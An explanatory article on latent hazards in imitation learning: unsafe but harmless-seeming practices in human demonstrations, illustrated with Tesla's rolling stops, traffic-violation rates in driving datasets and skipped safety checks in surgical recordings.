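# Rare latent hazards in human demonstration data

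## What is a latent hazard in demonstration data?

A latent hazard in demonstration data is an unsafe practice that a competent person followed during a recording and that did no harm because the conditions that would have made it harmful were absent. The problem arises in imitation learning, a branch of machine learning where developers train a system to reproduce recorded actions instead of writing rules for it. They use this method for cars, surgical and household robots, and programs that write software. Each recording, called a demonstration, contains the sequence of situations a person faced and the actions they took. Training on many demonstrations produces a policy, a rule that maps what the system observes to what it does. If some demonstrations contain careless habits that never caused harm, the policy may learn those habits along with the skill.

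### From the junction to the policy

A driver comes to an all-way stop in a quiet suburb early on a Sunday. She slows to about 5 mph, glances left and right, sees nobody, and rolls across the line. If a cyclist had come out from behind the parked van on her right, she might have hit them, but none did. The car's cameras and sensors record the approach, the sign, the empty road and her speed. The recording looks like good driving because there is no collision or hard braking and she reaches her destination. Engineers add it to many others and train a policy on them. Some months later, a car running this policy rolls through a similar junction without stopping.

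Tesla's engineers first wrote such a roll into software by hand. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, describes a "rolling stop" function that the company released to testers of its Full Self-Driving software in October 2020. The function let a car pass an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph if seven conditions held, including that the car detected no relevant moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles to switch the function off, and knew of no related collisions or injuries. A year later it recalled 362,758 vehicles for several faults at junctions, including incomplete stops, according to Fortune (2023).

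By August 2023 the company was testing a version that had learned to drive from video. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) describes a drive that Musk streamed live. Musk said the system had no line of code for stopping at stop signs because it mimicked human drivers. At one junction the car slowed, crossed the painted line and carried on. Ashok Elluswamy, the head of the software team, said that only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs, and Musk said Tesla had specially trained the system to obey the sign because regulators insisted. One drive doesn't prove that the rolling stop came from the videos, but it is what one would expect from a system trained this way.

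The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which treats the task as ordinary prediction. A developer who follows the recipe in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) collects demonstrations, chooses a model with adjustable parameters, chooses a loss function that measures how far the model departs from the recorded actions, and adjusts the parameters to make the loss as small as possible. For policies that output probabilities, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the loss as the negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions:

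$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(o,a)\in D} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$$

Here $D$ is the set of recorded pairs of an observation $o$ and the action $a$ that the person took, $\theta$ stands for the parameters, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid o)$ is the probability that the policy assigns to that action. The penalty for a pair is about 0.1 if the policy gives the recorded action a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gives it a probability of 0.01. The developer therefore makes the person's actions as probable as possible in the situations where the person took them.

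No term in the sum depends on what happened after the action or on what could have happened. The method relies instead on the quality of the demonstrator. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explicitly assumes that the expert acts optimally. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran point out in *SafeMIL* that standard imitation learning also implicitly assumes that demonstrations are safe, and *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) warns that they may not be.

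Suppose a training set holds 100 approaches to empty stop-sign junctions that look alike to the policy, and drivers rolled through without stopping in 90 of them. If the policy rolls with probability $p$, these recordings contribute $-90\log p - 10\log(1-p)$ to the loss, which is smallest at $p = 0.9$. A policy that fits the data perfectly therefore rolls nine times out of ten. This 90% is the within-context share of the practice, the fraction of demonstrations that contain it among those from a kind of situation the policy can distinguish from others. The overall share is the fraction among all demonstrations, and it can be tiny even when the within-context share is high. If empty stop-sign approaches make up one demonstration in a thousand and Elluswamy's remark holds for them, rolling has a within-context share of 99.5% and an overall share of just under 0.1%.

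### Hazard without harm

Three quantities describe a practice of this kind. The overall share $s$ measures how common it is in the demonstrations. The trigger probability $q$ is the chance, each time someone follows the practice, that the condition which turns it into harm is present; at the junction, the trigger is the cyclist. The severity $h$ is the harm that then follows. Over $N$ demonstrations one expects

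$$\text{expected harm} = N \times s \times q \times h$$

A latent hazard has a serious harm $h$ and a trigger probability $q$ that is above zero but low enough for people in the recorded demonstrations to follow the practice without encountering the trigger.

Safety engineers have long separated a dangerous state from its consequences. The Eclipse Foundation, an open-source software organisation, uses the definition from Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), under which a hazard is a system state that leads to a loss when it meets "worst-case environmental conditions". The state is a hazard even if no loss occurs for years. Engineers who apply ISO 21448, a standard for the safety of driving functions, look for "triggering conditions", which are slightly different. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* explains that these are features of a driving scenario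 that set off a reaction in the system, which may then lead to danger. The cyclist at the junction is not a triggering condition in this sense, because the car is already rolling and the cyclist sets off no reaction in it.

People who judge by outcomes disagree. After the first Tesla recall, Musk wrote that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022). This defence has some merit, because the function operated only when the car detected nobody, so its designers had tried to push $q$ towards zero. But a detector that misses an occasional cyclist leaves $q$ above zero, and a full stop gives car and cyclist more time to avoid each other. In its own filing, Tesla reported no known collisions but said the practice may increase the risk of one. In an information request for a later investigation, NHTSA likewise described the alleged defect by the car's conduct, as responses to signals,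 signs or lane markings that may amount to traffic violations.

The word "latent" comes from accident research. The psychologist James Reason (2000), in *Human error*, traced nearly all accidents to a combination of active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or the machine, and their effects are usually short-lived. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers, builders, procedure writers and managers, and can lie dormant for years before they combine with an active failure and a local trigger. By this classification, the driver at the junction commits an active failure that is over in two seconds. Once engineers have built the roll into a policy, it lies dormant in every car in the fleet as a latent condition. Calling it latent while it is still only a recording stretches Reason's term somewhat. But the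 term still fits in the way he thought most useful, because people can find and repair the hazard before an accident, whereas the next individual slip is hard to foresee.

Reason also observed that the best people often make the worst mistakes. The sociologist Diane Vaughan showed how a whole group of them can do so in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986 after rubber seals called O-rings failed. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recounts that she expected to find misconduct, but when she examined three controversial decisions that looked like rule violations, she found that staff had followed NASA's rules. They had come to see as ordinary what outsiders called deviant, a process she named the normalization of deviance. The seals suffered damage on mission after mission, yet the shuttle came home. Vaughan writes in *System Effects* that each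 safe return reinforced the belief that the problem did not threaten flight safety. She found the same pattern, involving foam debris, behind the loss of Columbia in 2003.

The analogy with NASA is loose, because a driver alone in her car has no launch schedule or review board, but the feedback carries over. If rolling through a junction led to a collision once in 10,000 times, a driver who did it twice a day would wait almost fourteen years, on average, for her first collision, and each day without one would reinforce the habit. *The normalization of deviance in healthcare delivery* (Banja, 2010) describes similar feedback in hospitals. A doctor told Banja about watching, as a student, a surgeon who touched the tip of an instrument to his plastic face mask, froze for a few seconds and kept operating with it. Five minutes later he did it again. A nurse explained afterwards that they would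 give the patient a lot of antibiotics. The patient recovered well, so a video of the operation would count as a success in a training set.

### Problems that resemble it

If the driver at the junction had hit the cyclist, the engineers could have identified the recording as a failed demonstration by its ending. Latent hazards occur in demonstrations that succeed, so checking the outcome doesn't reveal them. Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, call success the historically primary measure of performance in imitation learning. For a robot benchmark in *MANIGUARD*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote the safety rules for household tasks separately from the goals. They found that 6% to 21% of the runs in which a policy completed its task also broke a safety rule. These runs came from trained policies, so they don't measure how often human demonstrators are careless, but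 they suggest that task success is weak evidence of safe conduct.

Burnwal and colleagues come closest to formalizing the latent hazard. They describe "non-preferred trajectories", which do the task well enough to earn a high return but violate a safety constraint. One of their examples is running a red light, and they suggest vehicle accidents as one source of such trajectories. Their category is broader than latent hazards because it doesn't depend on whether a trigger was present.

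A latent hazard also differs from a wrong label. In behaviour cloning, the recorded action serves as the label, so a label is wrong when the log misstates what the person did. For example, a speed sensor might read zero while the car moves at 5 mph, or a faulty clock might pair each camera image with the steering from half a second later. The log of the Sunday roll is accurate, so its labels are correct.

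Somebody could also plant unsafe recordings on purpose, which security researchers call data poisoning. In one form, the backdoor, an attacker teaches the policy to misbehave whenever some signal appears, such as a yellow sticker on the stop sign. Researchers call that signal the trigger too, which can mislead, because the sticker changes what the car does, while the cyclist behind the van changes only the outcome of what the car does. Nobody plants a latent hazard deliberately, so there is also no tampering to trace.

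A latent hazard, such as the rolling stop, is already in the demonstration data, and another million ordinary drives would add rolling stops in the same proportion as before. Gaps in the data are a different problem, which developers can address by recording more situations. For example, few demonstrators meet a cyclist at arm's length, so the policy has few examples of how to brake or swerve. A related gap is covariate shift, in which a policy's own errors lead it into situations unlike those in its training data. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* counts covariate shift among the primary obstacles to trustworthy deployment.

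### Hard cases

A practice is unsafe if a feasible alternative would have served the same purpose with less expected harm. The definition of a latent hazard needs this comparison because the three quantities alone would also count some practices that lower risk. For example, a driver might check that nothing is coming and then cross a solid centre line to leave room for a child on a bicycle. She breaks a rule and lowers the risk, but her manoeuvre still has a trigger, an oncoming car over the crest of a hill, and a severe harm if the trigger appears. Waiting behind the child may be the safer alternative on a hilly road, but it may not be on a straight one with a clear view. The rulebook is useful evidence of whether a practice is unsafe but cannot settle the question, since Vaughan's engineers followed the rules and their practice was still unsafe.

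Banja describes a phlebotomist in a neonatal unit who would put on her gloves, tear off one fingertip, and feel for the baby's vein with her bare finger. She broke an infection-control rule to spare the baby repeated needle sticks, and stopped only after three confrontations with her supervisor. Whether the torn glove lowers expected harm depends on how often she would miss the vein with an intact glove and how often a bare finger passes on an infection. A video of her draws would not show either rate. It would also overrepresent the benefit, which is visible at every draw, while an infection would show up days later, if at all.

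Some surgical steps are dangerous but necessary, such as cutting close to a large artery to remove a tumour. High stakes alone do not make such a step a latent hazard when every alternative is worse. The surgeon can still create a hazard by how she carries it out, for instance by cutting before she has identified the vessel. A necessary step and a latent hazard can also occur together, as in a fatal case in which Banja served as an expert witness. An anaesthesiologist switched off a ventilator for what should have been a few seconds so that the surgeon could take an x-ray. Somebody had set the operating room's alarms to stay suspended indefinitely, possibly because the beeping was irritating, so no alarm alerted the anaesthesiologist when the ventilator stayed off. The patient never recovered from the lack of oxygen. The silenced alarms were the latent hazard, and the failure to restart the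 ventilator was the trigger. If the ventilator had been restarted on time, a recording of the operation would have looked like routine surgery, even with the alarms silenced.

The relevant $q$ is the one for the setting where the policy will run, which can differ greatly from the one for the setting where the person worked. Suppose a programmer writes a script to sort her own photographs, pastes a password into it, runs it once and deletes it. Her $q$ is practically zero, and the shortcut is sensible. A company then trains a coding policy on a recording of her session and uses the policy to write payment software. The recording contains every line she typed but perhaps no sign that the script was disposable. Ahmed and colleagues make a similar point about robots: a spilled jar of liquid is a serious threat in the home of an older adult and may matter less in an industrial setting. It is therefore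 hard to label a dataset once for every use, because the same demonstration can be harmless in training one product and a latent hazard in training another.

### A million demonstrations

The outcomes of demonstrations give little evidence of a latent hazard. Suppose a training set holds one million demonstrations, 0.1% of them contain an unsafe practice, and the practice causes an accident once in 10,000 occurrences. Suppose also that the trained policy follows the practice in 0.1% of a billion runs.

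| | Training set | Deployed policy |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations or runs | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| Occurrences of the practice | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected accidents | 0.1 | 100 |

The chance that the training set contains no accident from this practice is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90%. In that case, an outcome filter, which keeps demonstrations that ended well, would keep all 1,000 unsafe ones. An analyst who knew of 1,000 harmless occurrences could conclude with 95% confidence only that the practice causes an accident less than about 0.3% of the time. That upper limit is thirty times the true rate. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one accident, the analyst would need about 30,000 occurrences, and therefore 30 million demonstrations. Searching for the practice itself could turn up 1,000 examples in the existing million demonstrations.

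The figure of 100 accidents depends on the policy following the practice exactly as often as its demonstrators did, but trained policies sometimes follow it less often or more often. It also depends on the trigger being as common around the policy as it was around the demonstrators. If the demonstrators drove on quiet Sundays and the fleet drives at school-run hours, when a hidden cyclist is, say, ten times as likely, the same 0.1% leads to about 1,000 accidents.

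## How often do driving logs record unsafe practice?

Researchers who count rule-breaking in recorded traffic report rates from about 1% to more than 50%, depending on the rule, the place and the method. They mainly use trajectories, which are records of each vehicle's position and speed several times a second, collected by drones or a self-driving car's sensors. Other researchers train driving policies on the same recordings. The counts measure unsafe practice only indirectly, because an analyst first has to turn each traffic rule into a test a computer can run, and the rate depends on how the analyst writes that test.

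### From traffic rule to count

An early attempt came from Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*. They took the German rules for dual carriageways and rewrote them in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Each rule has the form

$$\Box(\text{premise} \Rightarrow \text{conclusion})$$

where the box means "at every moment". In the rule for a safe lane change, the premise is that a car is crossing a lane boundary, and the conclusion is that it has a safe distance to the car behind it. A program replays the recorded traffic and checks every vehicle at every time step.

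Esterle and colleagues replayed two merging scenes, one German and one Chinese, from the public INTERACTION dataset. In both, roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the car behind. German drivers followed the car ahead too closely about 8% of the time, and Chinese drivers about 4%. About 1% of vehicles in the German scene and just over 2% in the Chinese one broke the zipper-merge rule, which requires cars from a lane that ends to take turns with cars from the lane beside it.

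The rate of lane-change violations was close to zero when the researchers divided the violations by the full length of the recording, because lane changes take up little of it. The rate was one in four when they divided by only the moments when the rule applied. A practice's overall share and within-context share differ in the same way. A policy can tell when it is changing lanes, so the one-in-four rate is the better guide to what it will learn.

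In *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior*, Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022) measured how often drivers depart from a rule and by how much. They used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of 103,354 twenty-second clips that Waymo's self-driving cars recorded in six US cities. The clips also track the surrounding traffic, so most of the drivers in them are ordinary motorists, although the paper calls their conduct "expert behavior".

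The score for following distance is based on the three-second rule, a recommended practice in the United States. Under this rule, drivers should leave at least the distance they will cover in the next three seconds. A driver's score is the actual gap divided by that distance, capped at 1. A car moving at 3 metres per second should leave 9 metres, so a gap of 8.5 metres scores 0.94. Just over half of the drivers kept the full distance throughout their clip, and almost 80% had an average score of at least 0.75. The rest averaged less than 0.75, which corresponds to a gap of under 2.25 seconds.

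The speed score is the speed limit divided by the driver's speed. Drivers kept to the limit a little over 60% of the time, and hardly any scored below 0.75, which means driving more than a third over the limit. Bogdoll and colleagues left out vehicles travelling at less than 80% of the limit because many were parked or stuck in a queue, so the results describe drivers who were free to speed.

The most recent of these counts comes from *SinD 2.0* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which used drones to track about 53,000 road users over 22.8 hours at six junctions with traffic lights in four Chinese cities. Its program matches each lane to its signal to detect vehicles that cross the stop line on red. It also flags vehicles that cross a solid lane line just before the junction or appear to travel the wrong way. The program found 19,550 violations by vehicles and 6,416 by pedestrians and other vulnerable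 road users.

| Recordings | What counts as a violation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| German merging scene (2020) | Changing lanes without a safe distance to the car behind | About 25% of lane changes |
| German merging scene (2020) | Following the car ahead at less than a safe distance | About 8% of the time |
| Waymo clips (2022) | Leaving less than a three-second gap | Just under 50% of drivers |
| Waymo clips (2022) | Exceeding the speed limit when free to do so | Just under 40% of the time |
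| Chongqing, worst junction for red lights (2026) | Crossing the stop line on red in a motor vehicle | 18.06% |
| Chongqing, worst junction for lane lines (2026) | Crossing a solid line before the junction | 52.86% |
| Xi'an (2026) | Apparently driving the wrong way | 4.28% |

These rates differ partly because driving differs from place to place. Even within the Chinese dataset, 57.70% of pedestrians in Tianjin walked mostly outside the crossing, against 8.94% in Changchun. The rates also depend on how each study defines unsafe driving. Esterle and colleagues found far more unsafe following than an earlier study of the same rule, and they attribute the difference to allowing for a one-second reaction time, which lengthens the required gap by about 28 metres at 100 km/h.

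Not every broken rule is an unsafe practice. A driver with a gap of 2.9 seconds breaks the three-second rule but endangers hardly anyone. Bogdoll and colleagues argue that people bend rules to keep traffic flowing, that others accept this, and that self-driving cars should learn to do it too. The argument is plausible for a driver who crosses a solid line a few metres early in a slow queue, but weaker for following distance, because staying three seconds behind the car ahead instead of one delays a driver by only two seconds.

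Li and colleagues counted near-conflicts instead of violations in several datasets, including Waymo's and nuPlan, a 1,282-hour collection of urban driving from the United States and Singapore. They defined a near-conflict as two road users being less than three seconds from colliding, or passing through the same spot less than three seconds apart. About 41% of the interactions in the Waymo data and 19% of those in nuPlan were near-conflicts, though Li and colleagues call the comparison approximate. These figures are of little use for measuring latent hazards, because a near-conflict requires two road users and the count therefore leaves out a driver who rolls through an empty junction.

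### Wrong signals and smoothed traffic

Recording errors make counts of violations unreliable. In the Waymo data, many drivers who seem to run a red light had a green one. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset*, examined more than 360,000 nine-second scenarios at junctions with traffic lights. The recording car detects the lights that face its own approach but often misses the others, so 71.7% of the signal states were missing or unknown. Some of the recorded states were wrong. In one scenario, several cars cross the stop line at speed while their signal is recorded as red. If the recorded signals were all correct, at least one vehicle would have run a red light in 15.7% of the scenarios.

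The researchers corrected the recorded signals by inferring the lights' colours from the traffic. A car that approaches the line fast without braking suggests a green light, and one that brakes to a halt suggests a red. Their program combines this evidence across the vehicles making each movement. It excludes vehicles turning right, because many junctions allow that on red. The program fills in missing colours and overrides a recorded colour if the evidence against it is strong enough. It then chooses the best match from the combinations of green lights that the junction could really show. An ordinary four-way junction has ten. Finally, it smooths away phases too short to be real and adds the yellow lights.

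With the corrected signals, the share of scenarios with a red-light violation fell from 15.7% (roughly 57,000 scenarios) to 2.9% (roughly 10,000). Both figures include drivers who crossed a fraction of a second after the light changed, so Yan and colleagues recalculated them, counting a crossing only if the light had already been red for a minimum time. As they raised this minimum from zero to five seconds, the rate fell with both the original and the corrected signals, but stayed lower with the corrected ones. The minimum also matters for safety, because cross traffic has usually not started moving in the first second of a red light but may be at full speed five seconds later.

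Even the 2.9% is an unreliable measure of how often people run red lights. The correction chooses signal colours by assuming that most drivers obey them. If a lone driver sped through a red light, the program could label the light green and erase the violation. It can also create violations by labelling a green light red. In a simulated junction where the researchers knew the true signals, the program got 96% to 98% of them right, so its errors could account for some of the remaining violations.

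The figure is also a share of scenarios, not of drivers. If five vehicles crossed a stop line in a typical scenario, 2.9% of scenarios would correspond to only about 0.6% of crossings. The gap between 2.9% and the 18.06% from Chongqing therefore doesn't mean that Chinese drivers run six times as many red lights. Li and colleagues also warn that the labels behind the Chinese rates contain errors from the maps, the tracks and the matching of lanes to signals, and they have not yet checked a large sample by hand.

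Wrong signal labels can also teach a policy something that no driver did. If a policy gets the light's colour from the dataset, and the dataset records a green light as red, careful drivers who cross on green become examples of crossing on red. A policy that sees the lamps through a camera would not have this problem, but it would still see the red lamp in a recording of a real violation, even after a correction program had changed the label to green. The same drive can therefore contain a hazard for one policy and none for another, depending on what each observes.

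The Waymo data may also make traffic look gentler than it is. In *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) compared the dataset with video they shot from a helicopter in January 2023, following driverless taxis through ordinary traffic in Phoenix. They concluded that the dataset under-represents sharp braking and short time gaps between successive vehicles (headways).

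The evidence on human drivers comes from queues moving off at a green light. The researchers also compared these queues with an older camera study of three US junctions, where the second driver crossed 2.31 seconds after the first, against 2.89 seconds in the Waymo data. For the sixth driver, the gap was 1.86 seconds against 2.21. The helicopter video supports this difference less clearly, because its 110 headways between human drivers did not differ significantly from those in the Waymo data.

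The finding on braking comes from 38 occasions on which a driverless taxi braked to a stop behind another car. Zhang and colleagues compared these with 775 stops in the Waymo data, and five of the 38 followed a pattern that the Waymo data made very unlikely. They do not settle on a cause. One possibility is that Waymo estimates each vehicle's position using frames from before and after each moment, which smooths out sudden changes. Another is that Waymo's clips come from several cities and date from before 2021, when its cars ran older software. If smoothing is responsible, it could hide hard braking that might otherwise help an analyst recognise a near miss. Errors in the same dataset may therefore inflate the count of one unsafe practice and reduce the count of another.

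### When the safe act is the rare one

If Tesla's figures are right, safe demonstrations are rare at stop signs. Ashok Elluswamy's figure of 0.5% for people who actually stop came from the company's own data, but Kothari's account of the August 2023 test drive gives neither the number of drives behind it nor the speed that counted as stopped. A test that counted any speed below 2 mph as a stop would probably find more stops than one that required the car to be stationary.

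If that figure is right, 1,000 recorded approaches to a stop sign would contain five full stops and 995 rolls. An engineer who discarded unusual behaviour as noise would remove the full stops and keep the rolls. One remedy is to give the full stops more weight in training. If a policy copies the proportions in its weighted data, each full stop would need 199 times the weight of a roll for the policy to make a full stop half of the time, and almost 20,000 times the weight for it to do so 99% of the time.

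Kothari does not explain how Tesla carried out the special stop-sign training that Elon Musk said was due to the regulators. The car rolled over the painted line, which suggests that the training had not fully worked by the day of the drive. Musk also said that large amounts of mediocre data do not improve driving. Nearly all of Tesla's data would be mediocre when it comes to stopping at stop signs, including recordings of people who otherwise drive well.

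The regulators had already objected to a version of the same manoeuvre, the rolling stop in Tesla's 2022 recall. That rolling stop was a hand-written function, so the company could switch it off. Version 11 of the software still contained more than 300,000 lines of explicit C++ instructions, and according to Musk, version 12 had basically none of them. If a system like version 12 learns a rolling stop from video, there is no separate function to switch off, so its developers have to change the training or add a check on what the policy does.

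### Violations by cars on the road

Later versions of Full Self-Driving have broken other traffic laws, and NHTSA opened investigation PE25012 on 7 October 2025. The opening summary, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), estimates that the investigation covers 2.88 million vehicles. It lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires, with 23 injuries and no deaths. In many of the reports, cars entered a junction against a red light. In others, they moved into oncoming lanes, tried to turn the wrong way into a road, or went straight on from a lane marked for turning.

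By December the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from manufacturers and four media reports. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), it asked Tesla how the system works, what caused the alleged defect and what Tesla has changed. The request also covers violations at railway crossings, but none of its questions mentions training data. Reuters reported in May 2026 that the investigation was one of four still active into Full Self-Driving and Tesla's older Autopilot system.

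In a newer case, NHTSA received a petition on 23 September 2026 alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petition linked to three videos as evidence. NHTSA opened a review on 9 October to decide whether to grant the petition. Its summary of the review, *ODI Resume* (2026), lists a fleet of about 1,000 vehicles and no crashes or injuries. The review was still under way on 12 October, when Lambert (2026) reported on it in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*.

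No regulator has traced any of these violations to training data, and some don't look like human habits. In at least some of the red-light crashes, the car appeared to stop completely and then drive on while the light was still red. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. Misreading the signals there would explain this pattern better than copying impatient drivers would.

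Speeding is more likely to be imitated, given how often people do it in the Waymo clips. Five former employees who labelled video for Tesla told Reuters that they regularly saw Full Self-Driving speeding, and that engineers and others above them treated this as a low priority. But Tesla also introduced a more aggressive driving mode called "Mad Max", and one employee said that labellers then regularly saw cars exceed the limit by 20 to 30 mph. Those speeds could result from how Tesla designed the mode rather than from the training data.

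In *Article 39*, an undated page of evidence for European approval, Tesla says that its neural network learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". It presents good handling of traffic rules and signals as a natural result of this learning. On the same page, Tesla requests an exemption that would let the car exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to suit the surrounding traffic.

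To support the request, Tesla examined 708 randomly selected samples of European driving in which the car had exceeded the speed limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, the car drove no faster than the median speed of the traffic around it. The comparison shows that the car fits in with other drivers, and Tesla considers such speeds appropriate. But it cannot reveal a danger that the other drivers share. For example, a car driving past a school at 35 mph in a 25 mph zone would pass the test if everyone around it were also driving at 35 mph.

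Tesla's collision figures are stronger evidence of safety. Tesla reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile, depending on the type of road, with Full Self-Driving than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. It acknowledges that the comparison does not control for traffic density, weather or time of day, and that drivers choose when to switch the system on. Even a fair comparison would average over all the driving on each type of road. School zones are a small part of that driving, so a hazard confined to them might barely change the average.

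## What unsafe practice do surgical recordings contain?

Surgical recordings show skipped safety checks and rough handling that usually did the patient no harm. In gallbladder removal, the best-measured example, surgeons operate without a recommended view of the anatomy in about 20% to 90% of cases, depending on the hospital and on who judges the view. At most about one operation in 200 ends in the major injury that the view is meant to prevent.

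### The recordings that train surgical robots

In keyhole (laparoscopic) surgery, the surgeon works through small cuts with long instruments and watches video from a camera called an endoscope. Hospitals can save the video, but *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) notes that the movement of the instruments is lost when the operation ends. One public collection, Cholec80, holds 80 such videos of gallbladder removals by 13 surgeons at a hospital in Strasbourg, according to *Extended KAFR*. Surgical robots can also log movement, because the surgeon steers the instruments from a console. Some hospitals study errors and teamwork using operating-room recorders, or "black boxes", which store synchronised video, sound and physiological data.

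Imitation learning needs recordings of actions as well as images, and for years researchers had few that included both. JIGSAWS, the main benchmark for over a decade, holds about three hours of bench exercises. *Open-H-Embodiment* (Nelson, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) released 780 hours from more than 50 institutions. Operations on people account for 499 of those hours, nearly all performed with CMR Surgical's Versius robot. The researchers used 601 hours of the data to train GR00T-H, a general policy for surgical robots. *Open-H-Embodiment* describes its demonstrations as mostly successful and recommends that future collections include failures, but adding failures would not remove any latent hazards from the successful demonstrations.

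Other teams have found ways to recover the missing movement. In *SurgVIL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimated the instrument's position by fitting a computer model of it to each video frame, with an average error of 6.3 to 9.5 mm. Yee and colleagues clipped sensors onto a surgeon's ordinary instruments and trained a policy on 849 recordings from four live rabbits. The policy then completed an appendix removal in three of four other rabbits, while a surgeon told it which stage of the operation it had reached. Both methods could eventually let developers train robots on recordings of routine operations, which would include whatever habits the surgeons have.

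### How SRT-H learned to clip and cut

To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon has to close and cut the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery, which supplies blood. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a robot to do this step on pig gallbladders outside the body. The robot succeeded on all eight test gallbladders without human help. This is encouraging, but eight successes rule out only failure rates above about 31% with 95% confidence.

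The demonstrations in *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) came from two non-clinical research assistants whom a surgical resident had trained. They steered a research version of the da Vinci robot through 17 short tasks. They grasped the gallbladder, placed three clips on the first tube, cut it, and did the same to the second tube, returning to the starting position after each clip or cut. One assistant worked on 31 of the 34 gallbladders. Together they recorded about 13,188 standard demonstrations and 5,155 recoveries, some 20 hours in total.

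In a recovery, the assistant deliberately put the robot in a bad position, for instance by missing a grasp, and then corrected it. The policy's upper level produces a task instruction, a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a flag that selects between them. The lower level turns the selected instruction into movement. The team switched the flag off for standard demonstrations and on for recoveries, so the policy learned when to use each kind of behaviour. A video on the project page for *SRT-H* (2025) shows the clip applier reaching for both tubes at once before the upper level corrects it.

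The recording method removed most of the consequences of a mistake. To get many demonstrations from each organ, the assistants used clips that could not lock and stopped the scissors before they closed. Hansen and colleagues later edited the movement data so that the scissors appear to close. The assistants placed a working clip or made a real cut only in the last repetition, so a badly placed clip would usually have left the tissue unharmed. Hansen and colleagues reviewed every demonstration for correct execution, which should have caught obvious misplacements, but they could not have detected a subtle one from the state of the tissue afterwards. Yee and colleagues' surgeon also practised each cut with the pedal pressed but the electric current off, and used current only in the final recording from each rabbit.

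SRT-H's training recordings also contain no examples of a person deciding that the tissue was not yet ready to cut, which is the hardest decision in the operation. Before recording, the assistants dissected each gallbladder until both tubes were clearly visible, and they discarded about 10% of the organs because of unusual anatomy.

### A safeguard that surgeons often omit

That decision matters because the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the intestine, lies close to the cystic duct, and a surgeon who confuses them can cut the wrong one. In *Patient and surgeon predictors of achieving the critical view of safety*, Addasi, Al-Sabe’ and colleagues (2025) name misreading the anatomy as the main cause of bile duct and blood vessel injuries during the operation.

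The critical view of safety, which Strasberg and colleagues introduced in 1995, is a check against this mistake. Before cutting either tube, the surgeon should clear the fat and fibrous tissue from the triangle between the ducts and the liver, separate the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver, and see exactly two structures entering the gallbladder. If the surgeon can't get this view, recent guidelines recommend considering a fallback, such as switching to open surgery or removing only part of the gallbladder.

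Estimates of how often surgeons achieve the critical view of safety vary widely. Addasi and colleagues followed 150 operations at a hospital in Jordan, where the surgeons' own notes recorded the view in 68.7%. *Critical view of safety in laparoscopic cholecystectomy* analysed 169 videos from Sichuan, China, using software whose results expert surgeons corrected. It found the view in 18 of 99 operations on gallbladders without inflammation and in 6 of 61 on inflamed ones. *Factors Influencing the Achievement of the Critical View of Safety* (Alnoor, Obadiel and colleagues, 2024) found it in 31 of 97 operations in Yemen. In *CRITICAL VIEW OF SAFETY*, a surgeon photographed 309 of her own operations and achieved the view in 79.9%.

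Surgeons' notes probably overstate the rate. Addasi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a quarter of surgeons who reported the view had not achieved it adequately. Even reduced by a quarter, the Jordanian figure would be about 52%, far above the rate in Sichuan, so practice probably differs between the two places as well.

Injuries are much rarer than omissions. Addasi and colleagues put major bile duct injuries at 0.3% to 0.5% of keyhole gallbladder removals. *Critical view of safety faster and safer technique during laparoscopic cholecystectomy?* cites an older figure of about 0.23%, from studies covering around a million operations.

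Suppose that 1,000 operations lead to five major bile duct injuries, and that all five happen when surgeons omit the view. If surgeons omit it in 85% of operations, as in the Sichuan videos, at least 845 of those 850 operations end without a major duct injury. At the omission rate in the Jordanian study, at least 308 of 313 do. The figures come from different hospitals, but the calculation suggests that surgeons who omit the view avoid a major duct injury at least 98% of the time. In the Jordanian study, surgeons omitted the view in 47 operations, removed the whole gallbladder every time, and injured no bile ducts.

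It is less clear that every omission is an unsafe practice. Addasi and colleagues call the evidence that the view prevents injuries controversial, and surgeons have other ways of identifying the duct. The case is stronger for pausing to confirm the view before cutting, because a pause takes so little time. In Jordan, residents, who were all supervised, paused in all 15 of their operations, while consultants paused in only 59% of their 135. Confidence built on years of uneventful operations might explain the difference, much as safe shuttle flights reassured NASA. Misunderstanding was also common in Sichuan, where 85 of the 105 surgeons who answered a questionnaire understood the basic idea of the view, but only five knew all three conditions without error.

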